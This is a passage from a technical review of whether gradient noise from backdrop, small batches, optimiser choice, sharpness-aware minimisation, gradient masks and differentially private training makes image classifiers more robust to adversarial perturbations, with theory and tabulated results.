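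Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate at a batch size of 20, then the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1. Across the trained networks, the average sizes of the weight and input gradients on the training images were strongly correlated. Large learning rates and small batches made both gradients small, as the theory predicts. These are measurements of gradients at training images, not of robust accuracy.

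### Gaps between small gradients and robustness

The inequality contains $\|W_1\|_2$, which the noise does not directly limit. In a ReLU network, doubling the first layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves the function unchanged but doubles $\|W_1\|_2$. Ma and Ying argue that gradient descent with small steps keeps successive layers balanced. In their FashionMNIST network, $\|W_1\|_2$ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over 20,000 iterations and was 2.27 after 50,000.

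That reply may not apply to the CIFAR-10 network in the backdrop experiments, which has batch normalisation after every convolution except the last. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the preceding weights, so SGD could shrink the first layer's weight gradient by enlarging that layer's weights, without making the function any smoother.

Ma and Ying's theory includes convolutional networks, which raise another problem. The inequality treats every entry of $W_1$ as a separate weight, but a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a filter with a single weight $w$ passes over two pixels, both equal to 1, and the next layer subtracts the second result from the first. The output is $w x_1 - w x_2$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is 1 − 1 = 0 because the contributions from the two positions cancel. They don't cancel in the input gradient, so raising one pixel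 by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the output by $0.2w$. The VGG-11 results suggest that the correlation often holds in practice, though the proof does not guarantee it.

Ma and Ying also bound how much the output can change near a training point, provided the weight gradients don't grow too quickly around the solution. The bound depends only modestly on batch size. At $k = 2$, reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 16 shrinks the main term by a factor of about 3.4. At $k = 1$, with 50,000 samples, ten million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, this term is about 4.5 million before it is multiplied by the other constants. The bound is therefore useful for finding quantities that might matter, but it doesn't certify any realistic network. It also covers only inputs close to training points, while attackers usually start from test images.

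### How confidence flattens cross-entropy

Most classifiers, including those in the backdrop experiments, are trained with cross-entropy loss, which cannot reach zero at finite weights. Late in training, the logits keep growing, which lowers the loss and also flattens it.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, make this explicit with a measure of sharpness in the last layer. For one input, it is

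$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \, \|\phi\|^2 \sum_j \hat y_j (1 - \hat y_j),$$

where $w$ is the last layer's weight matrix, $\phi$ is the vector of features that enters it, and $\hat y_j$ is the probability of class $j$. A smaller $\kappa$ means a flatter loss. The sum goes to zero as one probability approaches 1, whether or not that class is correct.

The two-class linear model from earlier has a margin of 5 and a distance of 1 to the boundary. Multiplying the model's scores by 4 multiplies $\|w\|^2$ by 16 but reduces $\hat y(1 - \hat y)$ from 0.0066 to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. By this measure, the loss becomes about 200,000 times flatter, although the distance to the boundary is still 1. For two classes, enlarging the logits starts to flatten the loss once the margin exceeds about 2.4. Below that, the growth in $\|w\|^2$ outweighs the drop in $\hat y(1 - \hat y)$.

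Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and followed the loss along the path of a weak $\ell_2$ attack. In their illustrated example with a factor of 50, the loss stayed nearly constant along most of the path, then rose abruptly. They interpret the flat stretch as a region of local robustness because they define robustness as a limit on how much the loss can rise. But this scaling is equivalent to lowering the softmax temperature, so it can't move the point where the predicted class changes.

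They also found that sharpness along the path of an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 rose at first, peaked where the prediction changed, and fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. A low $\kappa$ can therefore indicate either a confident error or a robust correct answer.

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that their theoretical guarantee is also flawed because it omits a first-order term. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual samples need not be. In Opazo's counterexample, the input 1 appears three times in the training data, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3 at this input. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 2.32 × 10⁻³, over 210 times the supposed upper bound of 1.10 × 10⁻⁵.

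The omitted term matters in trained networks too. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images by 0.1% of each feature vector's length. For every network and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed, and the omitted term was typically about ten times larger than the curvature term. Opazo derives a valid replacement bound for changes to the features. Applying it to changes in pixels also requires a limit on how fast the earlier layers' outputs can change.

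Under cross-entropy, stability can even permit solutions that memorise random labels. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, consider $n$ equally spaced points between −1 and 1, with any labels. They construct a network whose output at every point is $\gamma$ times its label, and prove that the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is at most of order

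$$(n^2 \gamma + 1)\, e^{-\gamma}.$$

This goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows, so gradient descent would be stable there at any fixed learning rate if the outputs were large enough. Under squared loss, every solution that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp.

Qiao and Wang study generalisation, but their construction also shows that a flat minimum does not guarantee robustness. The output is almost linear between neighbouring points, so with 101 points and alternating labels, every point is about 0.01 from a change of class, however flat the minimum. They prove that flatness makes the function smoother where its predictions are uncertain, but this guarantee weakens as certainty rises. Noise may therefore have more influence early in training, or when weight decay keeps the logits small, than once the network is very confident.

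Measuring flatness on attacked images avoids part of this confound. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) connects the robustness of adversarially trained networks to the flatness of their robust loss, which is the loss on attacked images. Large logits increase this loss when the network misclassifies those images, so confidence alone can't easily flatten it. Training with backdrop doesn't use attacked images.

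### Proofs that training can reach fragile networks

Other theory predicts that gradient descent will find fragile networks even when robust ones exist. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks trained with logistic or exponential loss. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise. They also assume that the inputs are nearly orthogonal and have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input.

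The first step is to construct a robust network in which each hidden unit responds to exactly one training input. Changing the prediction on any training input then takes an $\ell_2$ perturbation proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is the best possible order of magnitude because the inputs are at most $2\sqrt d$ apart.

Gradient flow doesn't converge to this network. Earlier theorems show that, once it classifies all the training data correctly, the direction of its weights converges to a stationary point of the problem

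$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2} \|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. This problem favours large outputs relative to the size of the weights, not large distances in input space. Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point is fragile when the number of training samples is small enough relative to $d$. A single perturbation, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, changes the prediction on every training input when given the appropriate sign.

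Suppose the training set has 1,000 exactly orthogonal inputs in 3,000 dimensions, half from each class. A network with two hidden units can compute the linear function $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top x / d$, which equals the correct label on every input. The table compares it with the robust construction.

| Property | Linear function, two hidden units | One hidden unit per input |
|---|---|---|
| Output on training inputs | ±1 | ±1 |
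| Length of input gradient | 0.58 | 0.037 |
| $\ell_2$ distance to an error | 1.7 | 27.4 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 2.3 | about 2,000 |

The linear network produces the same outputs with far smaller weights. If both networks had the same total squared weight, the linear network's outputs would be about 870 times larger and its training loss would be lower. In this setting, the pressure towards low loss and high confidence favours the fragile linear network.

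The same pair of networks shows a weakness in the argument from flatness. If both networks have output weights of size $v$, and their first layers are adjusted to keep the outputs at ±1, then the squared length of the weight gradient at every training input is $3{,}001 v^2 + 1/v^2$ in both. Under squared loss, both networks fit the data exactly and are equally flat by Ma and Ying's measure, but one's distance to an error is about 16 times the other's. The inequality still holds because the fragile network has a larger $\|W_1\|_2$.

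*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the earlier result, which covers only training inputs and fairly small datasets, to test inputs and larger datasets. It assumes that the data form $k$ clusters with nearly uncorrelated centres and that each cluster has a single label. With slightly more than $k$ training samples (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors), gradient flow that reaches a low training loss converges to a network with low test error. That network is vulnerable to an adversarial perturbation of test points, even though a robust network exists. The perturbation depends only on the data distribution, so it works on different inputs and different trained networks.

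These results show that good generalisation and fragility can have a common cause. As gradient flow continues, the weights grow without limit and the training loss goes to zero. Robustness depends only on the direction of the weights, so growth in their size raises confidence without affecting robustness.

However, these assumptions are far from the conditions in CIFAR-10. Frei and colleagues' theorem allows only nine clusters for 3,072 input values, exactly orthogonal centres and tight clusters (a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ per value). The theorem of Vardi and colleagues requires fewer training samples than input values, although in their experiments the same perturbation still fooled networks trained on much larger datasets. Neither proof covers large steps or noisy gradients, so they don't contradict Ma and Ying. Noise could still lead training to a more robust solution than gradient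 flow would.

### The noise covariance of backdrop

When backdrop drops whole samples and keeps a fixed number of them, it is identical to mini-batch SGD, so Ma and Ying's results apply under the same assumptions. On CIFAR-10, backdrop instead dropped points on a 6 × 6 grid within each image, which produces noise with a different covariance.

Suppose sample $i$ has $M$ patches, which contribute $g_{i,1}, \dots, g_{i,M}$ to its gradient $G_i$, and the mask keeps exactly $K$ of them. Averaging over $B$ independently drawn samples, each with its own mask, gives a gradient with covariance

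$$\frac{1}{B} \left[ C + \frac{M^2}{K} \left(1 - \frac{K}{M}\right) \bar S \right].$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the full sample gradients $G_i$, and $C/B$ is ordinary mini-batch noise. Masking adds the second term, which extends the earlier variance formula from a single weight to many. The matrix $\bar S$ is the covariance of the patch contributions within a sample (with divisor $M-1$), averaged over samples. Mini-batch noise moves the weights in directions in which gradients differ between images, and masking adds movement in directions in which patch contributions differ within an image.

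Golkar and Cranmer do not require the patches to be independent, and the grid points on CIFAR-10 can depend on overlapping regions of the image. Correlation reduces the extra noise. For one weight, suppose the patch contributions all have the same mean and variance $s^2$, and any two from the same image have correlation $\rho$. The total variance is then

$$\frac{M^2 s^2}{B} \left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{K}\right).$$

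The next table shows how many times larger the variance becomes when backdrop keeps 4 of 36 patches in every image, compared with keeping one ninth of the images whole.

| Correlation between patches | Keep 4 of 36 patches | Keep one ninth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 9.0 |

Masking 89% of the patches is equivalent to reducing the batch size ninefold only if the patches are uncorrelated. Golkar and Cranmer do not report the correlation for CIFAR-10, but it is probably well above zero because all the points in an image share the same label and error signal. Backdrop may therefore have added much less noise than a batch one-ninth the size would. Patches that are far apart in a random texture are probably less correlated.

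### Which predictions carry over to backdrop

The one-weight stability calculation extends easily to masked patches. Let $a_i$ now be the derivative of the network's averaged output on sample $i$, and $V_i$ the variance that masking adds to this derivative. With squared loss, an exact fit and batches of one, stability requires

$$\eta \cdot \mathrm{mean}\left[a_i^2 (a_i^2 + V_i)\right] \le 2 \cdot \mathrm{mean}(a_i^2).$$

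If there is one training sample with $a = 1$ and the derivatives of its 36 patches have a standard deviation of 2, keeping four patches gives $V \approx 0.89$, which lowers the largest stable learning rate from 2 to about 1.06. At a learning rate of 1.5, this solution would therefore be unstable under backdrop but stable under ordinary training.

This could give backdrop an advantage over sampling noise in convolutional networks. When contributions from different patches nearly cancel, the full weight gradient is small, but $V_i$ can still be large. Backdrop may therefore rule out some solutions where cancellation keeps the weight gradient small despite a steep input gradient, provided the cancellation is between grid points and not within the region each point covers. This is a hypothesis from a one-weight calculation. Nobody seems to have proved it for networks with many weights, or shown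 that the solutions backdrop rules out are the fragile ones.

The proofs about fragile networks also suggest a limit on when backdrop's noise can improve robustness. Backdrop's masked gradient is correct on average, so with very small steps the noise averages out and training closely follows gradient flow over any fixed period. Any gain in robustness from the noise would therefore have to come from steps large enough that it doesn't average out.

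Cross-entropy weakens the prediction further. In a two-class model, the curvature from each sample contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at the decision boundary and 0.0066 at a margin of 5. The stability condition therefore restricts confident samples very little, with or without masks. If backdrop did make its CIFAR-10 models more confident, the mechanism that might have made them more robust would have weakened during training.

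## Experiments on batch size, optimisers and masked gradients

Smaller batches produce more sampling noise, the same kind of noise that backdrop produces when it drops whole samples. If this noise steers training away from functions that change steeply with the input, networks trained with small batches should be harder to fool than those trained with large ones. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) compares the two directly.

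### Batch size in ordinary training

Yao and colleagues trained each network until its training loss was 0.001 or lower. They used no dropout or weight decay and repeated every experiment at least three times. They attacked the networks with FGSM, using $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 (about 2.5/255 and 5/255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The table gives their test results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, which is small at a flat minimum.

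| Batch size | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM, ε = 0.01 (%) | FGSM, ε = 0.02 (%) | Length of input gradient | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 30.4 | 20.4 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 31.2 | 23.6 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 77.3 | 44.8 | 32.6 | 21.5 | 0.77 |
| 128 | 78.8 | 39.1 | 25.2 | 14.0 | 1.33 |
| 256 | 78.5 | 34.9 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 3.34 |
| 512 | 79.3 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 16.9 |
| 1,024 | 78.5 | 21.6 | 8.4 | 13.3 | 51.7 |
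| 2,048 | 77.3 | 16.3 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 80.2 |

Clean accuracy hardly depends on batch size, but accuracy under attack falls steeply once the batch size exceeds 64. Batches smaller than 64 add more noise but don't improve accuracy under attack any further. Other networks showed the same decline. With ε = 0.02, accuracy under attack fell from 38% at a batch size of 256 to 16% at 2,048 for a second CIFAR-10 network, and from 34.5% at 64 to 28.4% at 256 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). On MNIST, with ε = 0.2, it fell from 53% at 64 to 19% at 2,048. The CIFAR-100 table gives the same test results for batch sizes of 256 and 512, which is probably a copying error.

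Batch size also affects batch normalisation, which both CIFAR-10 networks used. Smaller batches make its statistics noisier, which adds noise to the forward pass that backdrop wouldn't. The MNIST network had no batch normalisation, so this noise can't explain the whole trend. Confidence probably doesn't explain it either, because all the networks reached a similar loss. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.999 for the true class on training images, which is too low for rounding to erase the gradient.

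The experiment's weakness is its attack. Yao and colleagues report that a ten-step version of FGSM made no difference, but in their results a third CIFAR-10 network has 15.3% accuracy under one step and 4.5% under ten. On MNIST, the ten-step attack was weaker, leaving 77.3% accuracy compared with 60.4% under one step. Athalye and his co-authors list this as a sign of gradient masking, though a poorly chosen step size could also cause it. Ordinary networks can keep much of their accuracy under FGSM and lose all of it under AutoAttack, as Gomes's plain ResNet-18 did. The small-batch networks might therefore have decision boundaries that are further away, or their loss might just be more curved, so that a single long step misses.

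The input gradients in the table seem to contradict the theory that noise makes a network smoother. At a batch size of 512, the gradient was less than half as long as at 32, yet the network was much easier to fool. Yao and colleagues conclude that input gradients don't correlate with robustness and suggest that large batches may produce less stable decision boundaries. But they measured the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is nearly zero on confident correct answers and large on confident errors. Over 20% of the test images were misclassified, so the average mostly reflects images that can't count towards robust accuracy. Ma and Ying's theory is about the gradient of the network's output, so a fair test would measure how steeply the logit margin changes on correctly classified images.

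Sharpness followed robustness closely, but Yao and colleagues warn against treating this as a general rule. For a one-weight model with loss $(\theta x - y)^2$, the curvature is $2x^2$ with respect to the weight and $2\theta^2$ with respect to the input. Solutions with different $\theta$ can therefore be equally flat in the weight but respond very differently to a perturbed input.

If backdrop's noise has the same effect as a smaller batch, these results suggest that backdrop would help robustness most when the batch is large. Golkar and Cranmer found the largest reductions in test loss with small batches, so backdrop may help robustness least in the settings where it improved test loss most.

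### Adam, RMSProp and plain SGD

SGD multiplies the whole gradient by a single learning rate. Adam and RMSProp also divide each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared the three optimisers on seven image datasets.

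They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and a PreActResNet-18 for the other datasets. They trained for 200 epochs without weight decay or batch normalisation, chose the learning rate by validation accuracy, and averaged three runs. They used attacks from Croce and Hein's work, which are considerably stronger than FGSM. The table shows accuracy at the middle of the three $\ell_\infty$ budgets they tried on each dataset.

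| Dataset | Budget | Clean (%): SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Attacked (%): SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.07 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 71.9 | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.03 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2/255 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 96.4 | 49.8 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
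| Caltech101 (objects) | 2/255 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 27.9 | 22.0 | 1.9 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 2/255 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

SGD gave the most robust network on every dataset in the table, and clean accuracy was similar across optimisers. SGD also led at nearly all other budgets. Among the few exceptions was the smallest $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-100, where RMSProp was ahead by 28.9% to 28.5%. But all of these networks are fragile. On CIFAR-10, none of the three optimisers gave a network with more than 1% accuracy at 4/255, which is half the usual budget for that dataset.

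Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with batch normalisation, which Golkar and Cranmer used in their CIFAR-10 network. SGD still led, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 dropped to 9.1% for SGD and 3.8% for each of the other optimisers. SGD also led on a dataset of spoken words.

In their explanation, Ma and colleagues treat an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They removed more than half of these waves from the training images, choosing the weakest or the highest-frequency ones, and accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. A network can therefore minimise its training loss without learning how to respond to the removed waves. The researchers then added random noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally, but noise in higher bands did more damage to the networks trained with Adam and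 RMSProp.

### Noise or the scaling of steps

Ma and colleagues analyse linear regression to explain why the optimisers differ. They compare gradient descent with sign descent, a simplified version of Adam and RMSProp that moves each weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. Both use the exact gradient, so there is no sampling noise.

A linear model with two input pixels shows the mechanism. Suppose the first pixel is always three times as bright as the second, so each input is $s(3, 1)$ for some number $s$, and the target is $10s$. The gradient always points along (3, 1). Starting from zero weights, gradient descent reaches (3, 1). Sign descent changes both weights equally, so it reaches (2.5, 2.5). Both fit the data perfectly, since 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 and 2.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 1 = 10. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can shift the first model's output by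 0.4 and the second's by 0.5. Sign descent's rescaled steps gave the second model some weight in a direction in which the data never vary.

Ma and colleagues show that, for an $\ell_2$ budget of ε, a linear model that fits perfectly has a worst-case squared-error loss of $\epsilon^2 \|w\|^2 / 2$. The weight vectors in the example have squared lengths of 10 and 12.5, so sign descent's worst-case loss is 25% higher. In their own simulation, which used three input values, it was about 15% higher.

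In this analysis, the gap comes from how Adam and RMSProp scale their steps. Noise could still play a part in neural networks, where all three optimisers use random batches, but another of the experiments also suggests that it isn't the cause. Ma and colleagues retrained the SGD networks with a momentum of 0.9 and kept all the other settings. Each step then includes 90% of the previous one, which with their settings makes the steps about ten times longer when the gradient is steady. Momentum also amplifies the effect of noise on the weights. Robustness changed little and in no consistent direction. At 2/255, it went from 21.3% to 20.2% on CIFAR-10, from 27.9% to 23.9% on Caltech101 and from 14.3% to 17.8% on Imagenette. If noise caused the gap between SGD and Adam, such a large change should probably have had a clearer effect. However, the networks could already have been in the range where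 more noise no longer helps, like those that Yao and colleagues trained with batches of 16 to 64.

Ma and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on each network's slope by multiplying the limits for its layers. This limit was lowest for SGD on all seven datasets, but it is a poor guide to how much robustness differs between optimisers. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, while average accuracy under random noise and attacks was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam. Robustness also depends on the logit margin, which they don't report. The networks trained with Adam might have had steeper slopes relative to their margins, as the theory predicts, but these measurements can't confirm it.

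The choice between Adam and plain SGD matters for any test of backdrop, because backdrop's noise would change the scaling of Adam's steps. If a weight's gradient is always 1, Adam divides it by 1. If noise adds a standard deviation of 3 but the average is still 1, Adam divides by about $\sqrt{1 + 9} \approx 3.2$, so the average step shrinks by about two thirds. With plain SGD, the average step for given weights would stay the same. An experiment with Adam would therefore mix the effect of the noise with the effect of smaller steps, while an experiment with SGD could keep them apart.

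### Batch size and optimisers in adversarial training

Studies of adversarial training have favoured different batch sizes. In 2019, Xie and Yuille found in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* that batch sizes of 1,024 or 2,048 did about one point better than 4,096 on ImageNet. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues found in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that a batch size of 512 gave 0.88 points more robust accuracy than 128 on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset. These results are compatible because the studies used different datasets and their batch size ranges don't overlap.

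We can infer little about ordinary training from either result. Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images, so any setting that helps the network fit and generalise on those images will usually raise robust accuracy. A larger batch might do this by giving a more accurate gradient. In ordinary training, the loss contains no attacked images, so noise can improve robustness only as a side effect. Batch size also had a smaller effect in these two studies, changing robust accuracy by about a point, compared with up to 34 points in the experiments of Yao and colleagues, although they used a weaker attack.

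The ranking of optimisers doesn't carry over reliably either. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay) and Muon, a newer optimiser. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, giving it about the same strength in every direction the update contains. For two networks, they also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for flat minima.

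They kept the batch size at 128 and used ten-step Auto-PGD as their default attack. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 after training against attacks of the same kind. Each cell gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint, then that of the last. The two WRN models are wide convolutional networks, and the two ViT models are vision transformers.

| Network | SGD (%) | AdamW (%) | Muon (%) | SAM (%) |
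|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 / 41.7 | 39.6 / 38.6 | 43.9 / 43.7 | – |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1 / 37.2 | 42.5 / 41.4 | 46.7 / 43.8 | 46.1 / 46.2 |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1 / 39.2 | 42.6 / 40.9 | 46.6 / 46.8 | – |
| ViT-B | 31.0 / 26.2 | 12.1 / 12.9 | 30.4 / 19.9 | 28.1 / 28.5 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 / 25.6 | 12.9 / 6.1 | 31.8 / 23.0 | – |

SGD beat AdamW on the smallest network but did worse than AdamW on WRN-34-20. The large gaps on the transformers come from failed training, since the best ViT-B checkpoint with AdamW classified only 17.9% of clean images correctly. On ImageNet, SGD led with 22.2%, ahead of Muon with 19.0% and AdamW with 7.6%, but Yan and colleagues say Muon needs more tuning there. They also selected the best checkpoints by robust accuracy and do not report how much results varied between runs, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence that one optimiser is better.

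Muon rescales its steps heavily and still did well on the wide networks, so rescaling doesn't always reduce robustness. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is a single vector, so Muon would change its length but not its direction and would reach the same weights as gradient descent. Sign descent goes wrong there because it rescales each weight separately. On real images, Muon could still strengthen directions that are only weakly present in the data.

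Yan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for Muon's stability. They prove that, with weight decay $\lambda$, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector stays below about $1/\lambda$, unless it started higher. With their weight decay of 0.0005, this limit is 2,000 for every layer, which is far too high to explain the measured robustness. They describe the limit as a structural property rather than a tight guarantee.

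### Flat minima without extra noise

SAM can help separate flatness from noise. Each update has four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the current batch.
2. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

SAM favours weights whose neighbours also have low loss. It adds no randomness beyond the random batches used in ordinary training. If training noise improves robustness by leading to flatter minima, SAM should also improve robustness.

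In the adversarial training experiments, SAM mainly prevented robust accuracy from declining late in training. With SGD, the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 dropped from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 37.2% at the end. With SAM, it was 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the end. On ViT-B, SAM's robust accuracy was about three points lower than SGD's at the best checkpoint but about two points higher at the end. These results support a link between flatness and lasting robustness when the loss is computed on attacked images. The same link can't be assumed for ordinary training, where a network can flatten its loss just by becoming more confident.

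There is also some evidence from ordinary training. Ma and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Wei, Zhu and Zhang, which found that SAM alone can improve adversarial robustness. Its theoretical part covers a linear classifier on artificial data with robust and fragile features, and shows that SAM can put more weight on the robust ones. Ma and colleagues point out that the original SAM objective also penalises large weights. This penalty could affect robustness independently of flatness, so a careful comparison would use the same weight decay with and without SAM.

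SAM is also an imperfect substitute for noise. In the earlier stability example, SGD with batches of one stayed near the solution with squared derivatives of 1 and 1 but moved away from the solution with 0 and 2. Moving the weight by a small distance $\rho$ raises the average loss by $\rho^2/2$ at both, so SAM does not favour either. Even if SAM failed to improve robustness, noise could still do so by steering SGD away from solutions that are equally flat on average but uneven across samples.

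### Masking gradients by a fixed rule

Of the published methods with an adversarial test, *Gradient Mask* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the most similar to backdrop. It applies masks to layers in the backward pass and is modelled on lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours and so sharpen the contrast between strong and weak signals.

1. It divides the layer's feature maps into 16 groups.
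2. For each group and each location in the image, it computes the length of the gradient vector.
3. It applies a filter that responds strongly where this length differs from its surroundings.
4. It sets the gradient to zero at the half of the locations with the weakest response, then passes the rest back to earlier layers.

Gradient Mask, like backdrop, leaves the forward pass unchanged, but it drops gradients by a fixed rule, so the same weights and batch always produce the same mask. It also doesn't scale up the remaining gradients, and the masked gradient generally differs from the full gradient on average. In the earlier example with four patches that contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6 to a gradient, a rule that always kept the last two would give 9 every time, while backdrop's random pairs average 12 after scaling, which is the correct total. If two patches contribute +1 and −1, a rule that always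 keeps the first pushes the weight in the same direction at every step, even though the full gradient is zero. Gradient Mask can therefore change which weights training converges to without adding noise.

The rule improved clean accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and from 75.5% to 76.0% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The choice of gradients to drop mattered. When Jiang and colleagues removed the filter and selected locations by gradient length alone, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 75.9%, below that of the unmasked network.

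For the adversarial test, Jiang and colleagues attacked the two ImageNet networks with FGSM, using only validation images that both networks classified correctly, which prevents the difference in clean accuracy from affecting the comparison. The masked network was more accurate under attack, but they show the result only as a plot and don't state the perturbation size in the text.

This test is too weak to show that Gradient Mask improves robustness. Jiang and colleagues didn't report any iterated, black-box or transferred attacks, so the usual signs of gradient masking would have gone unnoticed. Even a convincing result would be little evidence about the effects of noise, because the method doesn't add any.

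They also don't say whether they switched the masks off before computing the attack. As with backdrop, leaving them on could make the network look more robust than it is. They had placed a mask after each of the first 14 of the ResNet-50's 16 blocks. If those masks were still active, the input gradient would have passed through all of them, each removing the gradient at half of the locations.

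## Experiments and theory on differentially private training

DP-SGD is a privacy method that adds Gaussian noise to the gradient. Researchers have attacked networks trained with it much more thoroughly than networks trained with masked gradients. This makes it a useful comparison for backdrop, although the noise DP-SGD adds doesn't depend on how gradients differ between samples.

### How DP-SGD changes the gradient

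Each update has five steps.

1. Draw a random batch of $B$ training samples and compute the weight gradient $g_i$ of each one separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$. A longer gradient shrinks to length $C$ but keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays the same.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
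5. Divide by $B$ and take an ordinary SGD step with the result.

In one formula, the gradient that updates the weights is

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right) + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right].$$

Adding or removing one sample changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most $C$, so noise proportional to $C$ can hide that sample's influence. The privacy budget limits how much one sample can change the probability of any training outcome. With a budget of 2, the probability can change by a factor of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, apart from a small chance of failure. A smaller budget requires more noise.

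The noise can be larger than the gradient. With $\sigma = 1.3$, $C = 1$ and a batch size of 256, its standard deviation is about 0.005 for each weight. In a network with 400,000 weights, the noise vector has a length of about 3.2, while the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Training still works because the noise partly cancels over many steps while the gradients add up.

Unlike Backdrop, clipping also biases the gradient. Suppose three samples have gradients of −1, −1 and 5 for a single weight. Their average is 1, but clipping at 1 changes the 5 to a 1, and the average becomes −1/3, so the weight moves in the opposite direction. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that clipping reduces the influence of samples that are difficult for the model, because these have the largest gradients.

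### The first attacks on private networks

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) compared SGD and DP-SGD on MNIST. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for 50 epochs with $\sigma = 1.3$ and $C = 1$, which gives a privacy budget below 5. The network classified 99.1% of clean test images correctly after SGD and 96.5% after DP-SGD.

The 2.6-point gap in clean accuracy between SGD and DP-SGD grew under attack. With FGSM, it reached 15.4 points at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.12. With 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 80.4% for SGD and 60.9% for DP-SGD. Lower clean accuracy explains little of this wider gap. Assuming PGD never corrected a mistake, the SGD network still correctly classified about 81% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 63% for the DP-SGD network.

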